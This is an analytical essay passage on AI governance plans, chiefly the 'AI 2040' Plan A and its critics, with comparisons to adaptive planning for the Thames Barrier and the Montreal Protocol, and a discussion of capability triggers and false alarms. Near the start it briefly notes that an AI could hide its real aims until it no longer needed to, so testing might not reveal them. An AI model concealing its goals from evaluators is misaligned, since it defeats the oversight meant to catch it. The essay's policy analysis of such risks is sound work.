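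Testing may not show whether they are, because, as Kokotajlo himself warns, a clever AI could hide its real aims until it no longer needed to. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares prefers a full shutdown of AI development, though he thinks Plan A might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to order one. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* gives the usual reply that no ban on all AI progress can last for millennia, and that the world would face the same choice again when the ban ended.

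### A story as a test

*AI 2040* is a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project does predict what would follow if governments adopted it. The researchers wrote it as a story because of what they call *scenario scrutiny*. When people try to write a detailed, plausible account of how their policy proposal succeeds, they often find that one part undermines another. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the researchers report that this happened repeatedly as they wrote and forced them to choose between ideas they liked.

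A consistent story can still be very unlikely. If a plan needs ten independent things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance, all ten will go right about 11 percent of the time. The exercise also tested China's side of the deal more thoroughly than America's because, as Alexander explains, America makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries act in their own interests and even try to thwart America.

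Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes the obstacles in the United States. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts would hear the companies' objections, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could make an executive agreement instead, but the next president could cancel it.

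Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan before publication, made a different complaint. In Mowshowitz's summary, Ngo considers the scenario an "optimistic forecast", which leaves readers unsure whether the writers included an event because they want it or because they think it's unavoidable. One example is the handover to AI in 2040, which Ngo would like to be much slower. Mowshowitz reports that the writers would too.

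Ngo advised removing every date later than the deal. Mowshowitz disagrees, because critics would have mocked a plan with no timetable. Ngo's advice is better for anyone who wants to use the plan as a roadmap. Nobody knows how long alignment research will take, and a government that had promised its voters superintelligence in 2040 would be under pressure to declare the research finished. The dates are more useful in the story, where they help readers check whether events fit together.

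The project's own odds for the plan are low. Rodriguez and Cox give a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it happens, and a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world both follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Timewell (2026), a Japanese business site that reread the plan in October, reports a 3 to 15 percent chance of adoption. Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that he had already changed his estimate, so the two adoption ranges may come from different dates.

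*AI 2040* also describes alternative plans. In Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading American developers use up their lead on safety work, and in Plan D companies keep racing. Plan S is a full shutdown. Timewell reports that the researchers consider Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50 percent.

A recommendation can be right even if it is unlikely to be adopted. A doctor should advise a patient to give up smoking even if she thinks the chance of success is one in ten. Poor odds would count against Plan A if campaigning for it took support away from a more achievable plan, but much of Plan A can begin without a treaty. The project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then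 invite China to match it. This sequence would also answer part of Friedman's objection, because Congress and the courts would have dealt with the main disputes before any deal.

### What happens if the deal breaks down?

Tom Davidson thinks the plan's basic logic is sound, but he makes the most precise objection to it in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Governments in the scenario pause most software progress from about 2030 but let computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so each 100-fold increase would make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5).

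| Year the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

The 2040 figure is much less certain than the 2033 one. The 2040 speed-up varies from about 240 to 1,600 times across the project's range for how quickly computing power grows after 2033. The fivefold rule corresponds to a λ of 0.7 in the growth model of AI research, where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ were 0.5, the speed-up would be 10 times in 2033 and 100 times in 2040. Training a model also takes time, so an explosion that needed ten generations of models could finish in 14 hours only if each generation took less than an hour and a half. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about five weeks, which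 is too short for most governments to reach an agreement.

How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that a faster intelligence explosion is hardly worse if an ordinary one was almost certain to kill everyone. But if the risk was only 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

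The plan's proposed solution is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the other country keeps sending encrypted permission. If one country breaks the deal, the other destroys the violator's data centres and expects to lose its own. That would bring computing power back to roughly its level before the deal, and so avoid hysteresis.

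For this to work, inspectors would have to detect a violation within hours and commanders would have to act on it almost at once. Davidson is most worried that they would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation holds each side back, but here the same fear would make a government hesitate to punish a cheat, because retaliation would hit its own data centres.

China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 percent. Both countries also keep some older chips in storage, safe from attack. The United States holds 80 percent of these and China 8 percent, the same shares as before the deal. If China carried out the threat, its computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. It would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots,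 or the Americans could soon rebuild.

Suppose China's leaders thought they would lose 60 percent of everything they valued through this destruction, and might lose all of it if they let the Americans continue. Other things being equal, they would act only if they put the chance of losing everything above 60 percent. If they put it at 30 percent, they would tolerate the violation, and American leaders who knew that would have less reason to keep to the deal.

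Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies before anyone checked it.

He prefers to begin by banning new computing power and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If this turned out to be unsafe, governments could switch plans by building data centres, though it would take a while. If they instead started with data centres and found that they couldn't verify the deal, they would have to demolish enormously valuable property before they could switch.

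His order has drawbacks too. With more computing power, developers can use large models that write out their reasoning in readable words. Better software might push them towards smaller models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Software is also easier to steal than a building full of chips, and the AI Futures Project adds in its reply to Krier that nobody can erase an algorithm from people's memories.

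Both sides are therefore trying to avoid a step they can't reverse. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, and people may refuse to destroy a data centre even though they could. Davidson's order looks better if governments would not carry out the threat, and his argument that they would hesitate is strong. The main weakness of his order is that secret projects could copy better software and run it on hidden chips. Davidson is unsure which order is safer, and favours starting with software mainly because that makes it easier to change course.

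### Who settles a dispute?

The two governments could also disagree even if neither cheats. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

The blogger 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the deal isn't much of an agreement. Countries usually sign treaties to replace threats with rules, as members of the World Trade Organization did when they accepted a procedure for trade disputes. Under this deal, each government would give its greatest rival the power to wreck its economy without knowing how the two would settle ordinary disputes. 1a3orn suggests that the result could be regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

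A researcher at the AI Futures Project replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if governments had to handle each case as it came. 1a3orn answered that governments would be less likely to sign without a procedure. Radar can detect a missile launch, but officials would learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who often disagree. A government might also use the threat for an unrelated purpose, such as crippling a rival that depended more heavily on AI.

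1a3orn is right about this gap, but a simple default rule would fill part of it. If companies could use a new training method only when both governments approved, the more cautious government would win every dispute. Letting them use it unless both objected would favor the bolder government every time. The United States and China could agree on the first rule in 2029, before either knew which would later want to move faster. Either rule would still leave open how to settle whether a company had broken it.

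The same critic worries that governments would be able to see most of what passes through AI systems when people use AI for business, engineering and politics. The plan lets companies run some AI without keeping records of what users ask, but only on the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It allows up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without that protection. The project's researcher replied that the deal would still work with a much larger private share. A larger share is worth allowing, because privacy is easier to protect in the original agreement than to add after governments have got used to the access.

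### Planning and muddling through

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea of a detailed advance plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that the proposal "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. He thinks societies should keep muddling through, except for a few risks, such as engineered diseases, that call for precautions.

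The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave that phrase its technical meaning in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought officials facing complicated problems couldn't follow the textbook method of settling their aims, listing every option and choosing the best, because nobody has the necessary information and people don't agree on aims. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, try one, and correct it later. For example, a city that doesn't know how traffic will respond to a new road charge can start with a small charge on one bridge and lower it the next month if it does harm.

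Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that this works only if existing policies are fairly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them change slowly. Krier expects AI development to meet those conditions well enough, with slower economic effects and no sudden leap to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project expects the opposite. Much of the disagreement about planning therefore comes from different expectations of how fast AI will develop.

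The project's researchers also use trial and error as an argument for their own plan. They argue that in a race, developers would have a few months at most to try different approaches to alignment before AI became too capable to control, whereas Plan A would give them ten more years. Companies would also have to publish their research, so academics and the public could learn from the mistakes too.

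This is a good reply to the charge that the plan prevents experiments. But delay gives people more chances to experiment within the deal, not with the deal itself. Governments could adjust a safety test every year, but they couldn't try joint control of chips on a small scale and drop it if it failed, as the city could with its road charge. A commenter on the reply similarly argued that compulsory openness is itself a very large change to make at the start.

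Krier also argues that researchers would know much less about AI safety if they had paused at GPT-2. The project agrees, and gives this as its reason to raise capabilities to expert level before the long pause. The GPT-2 example is a good argument against stopping too early, but it provides no evidence about how much people could learn from a system they can't control.

Mowshowitz quotes a compromise suggested by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress could agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them all more open to a slowdown. Those who expect no crisis would lose nothing by agreeing. Mowshowitz likes the idea but questions whether people would honour it, since they have ignored many earlier red lines. Unemployment is also a late signal. The AI Futures Project thinks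 AI could automate AI research while most people still had jobs, and by then an intelligence explosion might have started.

### Which problems can wait?

Every plan here leaves something for a later phase. Ord leaves ethics until humanity is safe. Kokotajlo and his colleagues leave aligning superintelligence to expert-level AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine the general argument for deferral, which is that if AI will soon be far better than people at solving problems, it may be wasteful to spend years now on a problem that AI could solve in a week.

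MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for some problems but not all. A problem may arrive before AI can help solve it. AI might make it easier to design a biological weapon before it makes it easier to defend against one, and a government that had waited would have no vaccine factories ready. Leaders would also have to make decisions much faster. If a century of events took place in a decade, the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. AI advisers could think fast enough to keep up, but presidents and parliaments would still have to read the advice and agree on it.

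Other problems have to be solved early because the chance to solve them disappears. A government that needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers has to keep some of them on its side. If AI could do all that work, a small group might rule without anyone else's cooperation, and people who had put off deciding who controls AI could no longer force a decision. Better advice from AI wouldn't help them, because the group in power would have no reason to follow it.

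Some agreements are also easier to make early, because nobody knows yet who will benefit. Two countries with similar chances of leading in space may both accept an equal division of its resources. Once one of them has the only fleet of robot spacecraft, it has little to gain from sharing. Technical details, such as how to build a settlement on Mars, can safely wait for better engineers.

By this reasoning, *AI 2040* is right to spread control of AI widely from the start of the deal. Its handling of the division of space is more doubtful. According to Alexander, the researchers feared that policymakers would find the idea too strange, so they moved it from the main story to an epilogue set after superintelligence arrives. In 2029, neither the United States nor China would know which of them would reach superintelligence first.

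## How can governance be planned when the order of events is unknown?

People who make rules early don't yet know who will benefit, but they also know little about the technology. David Collingridge, a British technology policy researcher, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. Once the harms are clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

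Changing a technology late is difficult partly because people have come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed, and they resist controls.

Technology Liberation Front treats Collingridge's dilemma as a version of the *pacing problem*, in which technology changes faster than law. The dilemma can also arise when technology changes slowly. Lawmakers had more than 40 years to regulate the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, but they had no reason to until chemists suggested in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

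Genus and Stirling find in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging deeply with the rest of his work, which includes ways to cope with it. He recommended keeping several options open, choosing technologies that still work tolerably well if a decision turns out to be wrong, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. The last of these is harder to apply to AI than it looks, because a thousand copies of one model all share the same flaws.

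### A map of possible switches

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) turned similar advice into a planning method. They tried it on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers.

| Step | What planners do |
|---|---|
| 1. Define success | In the Dutch case: no floods for 100 years, and water shortages about once in ten years at most |
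| 2. Look for gaps | Compare today's system with futures in which, for example, the sea rises 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 |
| 3. List measures | Raise the lake's level, install bigger pumps, grow crops that tolerate salt |
| 4. Estimate how long each will be enough | The current policy lasts about 30 years, and modest improvements add about ten |
| 5. Map the routes | Show which measures can follow which |
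| 6. Choose preferred routes | Keep two to four that suit people with different priorities |
| 7. Prepare to switch | Decide what to monitor and which reading sets off which action |
| 8. Write the plan | Separate what must happen now from what can wait |

A measure reaches its *adaptation tipping point* when it no longer meets the objectives, and the date when this is expected to happen is its "sell-by date". A measure can reach this point without any sudden change in the world, for example when a sea wall becomes a few centimetres too low.

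The map resembles a metro map, with stations where planners can change lines. In one example from the paper, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Measures A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario, and Measure C would work in all but one. Measure B would last only about five years before planners had to switch to another measure. B could still be a good choice if it is cheap and planners would learn during those five years whether C is safe.

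Some choices rule out others. If the Dutch government used bigger pumps to keep the IJsselmeer at its present level, it could no longer raise the level to store more water. The map shows this conflict, which a list of separate policies would hide.

Planners monitor *signposts*, such as the sea level, and set triggers at particular values. They don't need to know the exact date of a tipping point. If a measure will last between 40 and 60 years and its replacement takes 15 years to build, work must start by year 25 unless new evidence has ruled out the early end of the range.

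The Dutch case is only weak evidence that the method works. Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the problem, relied partly on expert judgement, and assumed that the climate and economy would change at a steady rate. They also acknowledge the older point that nobody can prove a planning method in the short term without a competing plan to compare it with.

### What the Thames plan changed

London has tried this kind of planning for longer. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. Like a roadmap, the plan has dated phases: maintain the defences and prepare until 2035, upgrade them until 2050, then replace or adapt the Thames Barrier. But the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the dates can change. Staff check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten.

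The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that close against high tides. Each closure leaves less time for maintenance, so closing the gates too often makes them less reliable, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The plan therefore has a trigger at an average of 50 closures a year (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021). The agreed response is to raise the upstream defences in two phases of half a metre each and let higher tides through.

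The first full review led to several changes, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time needed to plan that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise defences upstream | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide the barrier's future | By 2050 | By 2040 |

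The second row is important because planning now has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, even though the downstream deadline stayed the same. The review also reopened the choice of barrier. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, but the costs and benefits of the alternatives turned out to be much closer than planners had thought, so all the options stay open until the decision.

Tracking more than one signpost was useful here. According to London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, which gave no reason to change the barrier's replacement date of 2070. But the barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the upstream work should come sooner.

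A trigger also has to allow for unusual years. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* reported that in the very wet winter of 2013–14 the barrier exceeded the 50-closure limit for the first time, and the mayor of London called for a review. But the trigger is a ten-year average, so if the barrier closed ten times in each of the other nine years, the average would be only 14.

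In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because staff were using the gates more than expected, according to Greenwich Wire (2026). IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives the cost as at least £20 billion. The 2023 plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. On that schedule, the government should have chosen by 2020 to have a replacement working in 2050, and would have to choose by 2030 to have one working in 2060. Officials may find a faster way, but even a good monitoring system can give its warning too late for the necessary work to be finished in time.

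### How early must the warning come?

For AI, a planner can set the trigger for starting work on a safeguard by working backwards from the level of capability to avoid. If the safeguard takes *L* months to put in place and capability doubles every *d* months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in that time, so the trigger has to be lower than the dangerous level by at least that factor.

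Suppose the safeguard takes 12 months and the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a working month. The 160 hours is only an example, since nobody has established the level at which the danger begins. The three doubling times below are within the range of published estimates for METR's time horizon.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in 12 months | Margin needed | Work must start at |
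|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3-fold | 49-hour tasks |
| 4 months | 3 | 8-fold | 20-hour tasks |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17-fold | 9-hour tasks |

These margins assume that someone notices the trigger at once. If tests run every three months and agreeing on the results takes another month, the full delay can be 16 months. At a four-month doubling time, that is four doublings, so the margin rises to 16-fold and work must start when AI systems reach 10-hour tasks.

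Underestimating how fast AI improves is usually worse than overestimating it. A planner who expects a seven-month doubling time sets the trigger at 49 hours. If the doubling time is actually four months, AI reaches the dangerous level in less than seven months and the safeguard arrives five months late. By then, AI can do tasks about 2.4 times as long as the dangerous ones. If the planner expects four months and it is actually seven, the safeguard is ready nine months early. That wastes some money, but usually much less than a catastrophe would cost.

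Even the choice of starting date can change the margin a lot. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts the task length at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling every 3.1 months. Counting from GPT-4's release a year earlier gives a doubling every 4.7 months. A 12-month safeguard needs a 15-fold margin at the faster rate but about a 6-fold one at the slower rate.

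Task length is also only an indirect measure of danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, so a model could get much better at them without becoming any more useful to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. METR's 50 percent success rate is the wrong standard for some attacks. A hacker whose AI breaks into a system in 5 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts. The same model also becomes less dangerous after companies repair the flaws it can exploit. Planners should therefore use task length only to judge how fast AI is changing.

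A gate can limit the damage from a late trigger. If a company is barred from releasing a model until the safeguard is ready, a trigger that comes five months late costs the company five months of sales instead of exposing the public to a model without the safeguard. Dangers that can arise during training need an earlier gate.

### A treaty that expected to be revised

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can tighten a phased schedule quickly. The table gives its limits on the main CFCs for richer countries.

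| Agreed in | Limit on CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, cut by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End production and use by 2000, with a few exceptions |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End them by 1996, with a few exceptions |

The 1987 schedule would have left half the CFCs in use, but it came with a procedure for changing it, which was more important. Governments had to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels. Scientists assessed the damage to the ozone layer, while engineers and economists studied which uses of CFCs had practical substitutes. Electronics companies, for example, found they could clean circuit boards with water or avoid the need to clean them.

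If governments could not agree unanimously, a large majority could tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits on chemicals it already covered. The change then bound every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical took longer, because each country had to ratify the amendment. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, after 1990, money from a special fund. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

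The procedure allowed governments to act soon after the facts changed, but it was only one reason for the success. By 1988, researchers had strong evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont, the largest producer, had announced that it would stop making them. Without that evidence and the substitutes for CFCs, the treaty might have stayed at a 50 percent cut.

Some of the same conditions apply to AI. A few companies make the most advanced models, as a few made most CFCs, and each fears losing business if it alone accepts limits. A fund or guaranteed access to AI could also give poorer countries a reason to join a treaty.

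AI also lacks other conditions that helped in phasing out CFCs. Experts could score each gas by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys, and the score hardly changed from year to year, whereas a given number of AI chips can do more each year as software improves. Most CFC users could buy something else that did the same job, but a company that wants the most capable AI will not regard a weaker model as a substitute.

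CFC emissions are also easier to detect than the training of a dangerous AI model. In 2018, scientists used air measurements to report that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Outsiders can see a large data centre and its electricity supply, but they can't see whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers.

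Speed is also a problem. Countries took almost three years to tighten the 1987 treaty for the first time, which was fast for diplomacy. If METR's time horizon continued to double every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold over the same period.

### Testing a policy in several futures

Planners can set a trigger only if they know what to watch. When they don't, they can use *scenario planning*, in which they describe several different futures and check how a policy would work in each.

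The Government Office for Science began its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and gave each two extreme outcomes. That made 32 combinations (2⁵). Researchers removed those that didn't make sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty and has five updated scenarios:

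- *Slow Burn*: progress slows, few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms.
- *Open Frontier*: progress slows, but AI is widely available and causes harms that are hard to contain.
- *Augmented Growth*: progress continues, people still supervise most work, and the economy booms.
- *Transformation Economy*: progress continues, many people lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad.
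- *Take-Off*: AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and companies neglect safety as they race.

Licensing AI models only when companies release them might be enough in Slow Burn. But in Open Frontier, people could modify and share models after their release, and in Take-Off the greatest danger might come from a model that a company used only internally. A duty to report serious incidents, including internal ones, would be useful in all five scenarios, though in some it wouldn't be enough. Income support for displaced workers would be essential in Transformation Economy but largely unnecessary in Slow Burn, so a government could design it now and start paying when job losses reached an agreed level.

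The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* builds five scenarios, each with two endings, around two main variables: whether AI research speeds itself up, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control advanced AI. In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data and progress slows. European governments encourage open models, which become cheap and useful. This works well in the calmer ending. In the other, an American company publishes a more capable model, a research group removes its protections, and criminals use the altered versions for a wave of cyberattacks. The two endings show that a good policy of encouraging open models can become dangerous at the next level of capability.

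Plateau also shows how quickly scenarios become dated. In it, AI progress has flattened by late 2026, which did not happen. The scenario can still be used for planning, since progress could slow later, but its dates need changing. The British government had a similar problem with its first set of scenarios, which it didn't publish until April 2025, about two years after work began.

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. This keeps officials from preparing only for the one judged most likely, but a ministry that can afford to prepare thoroughly for only two scenarios still has to judge for itself which two matter most.

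### Triggers in AI law and treaties

Some AI laws already have triggers based on the amount of computing used for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached or will reach that level. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

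These triggers are useful because a company can calculate the number before training starts, but the link between computing and danger changes over time. If software efficiency triples every year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can match one that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, which gives the Act a little of the Montreal Protocol's flexibility.

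The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Such a list would help most if it also specified who decides that someone has crossed a line and what response that triggers.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. It would also restrict research into more efficient methods, to stop better software from undermining the limit. A limit this low avoids the problem of late warnings because companies passed it years ago. But governments would have to accept the losses from stopping before they agreed on how close the danger was, a disagreement that if-then commitments were meant to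 avoid.

All of these plans fail if people can't tell whether a trigger has been reached. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could have known whether the model had reached a 20-hour trigger. A plan should include a rule for such cases. If the rule is to act when the top of the range reaches the trigger, companies have a reason to pay for more precise tests.

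People can also affect when a trigger is reached, and the operator of London's barrier can do so for good reasons. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* includes a plan to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods, which would prolong its life but also reduce the number of closures. Londoners can see the gates close, but they can't watch an AI company's tests in the same way, so when a company changes a test, someone else should keep running the old version for a while.

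Switching to another route is impossible if an earlier step can't be undone, so Davidson prefers to start with the steps that are easiest to reverse. But keeping options open also has drawbacks. Planners who reserve land for a new barrier can't allow houses on it in the meantime, and a company that delays publishing model weights also delays researchers who would use them well.

The Thames plan's five-year checks would be far too slow for AI. A measure that doubles every four months doubles 15 times in five years, growing about 33,000-fold. Governments can save time by approving a response before the warning comes, but responding quickly also makes false alarms more harmful.

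Suppose a monthly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46 percent. Waiting for two alarms in a row before acting reduces the chance of a mistaken response to less than 3 percent if the errors are independent, but it delays the response to a real warning by a month, during which capability grows by about 19 percent. Officials could respond to the first alarm with cheap, easily reversed steps, such as extra tests and tighter limits on internet access, and reserve an expensive shutdown for the second.
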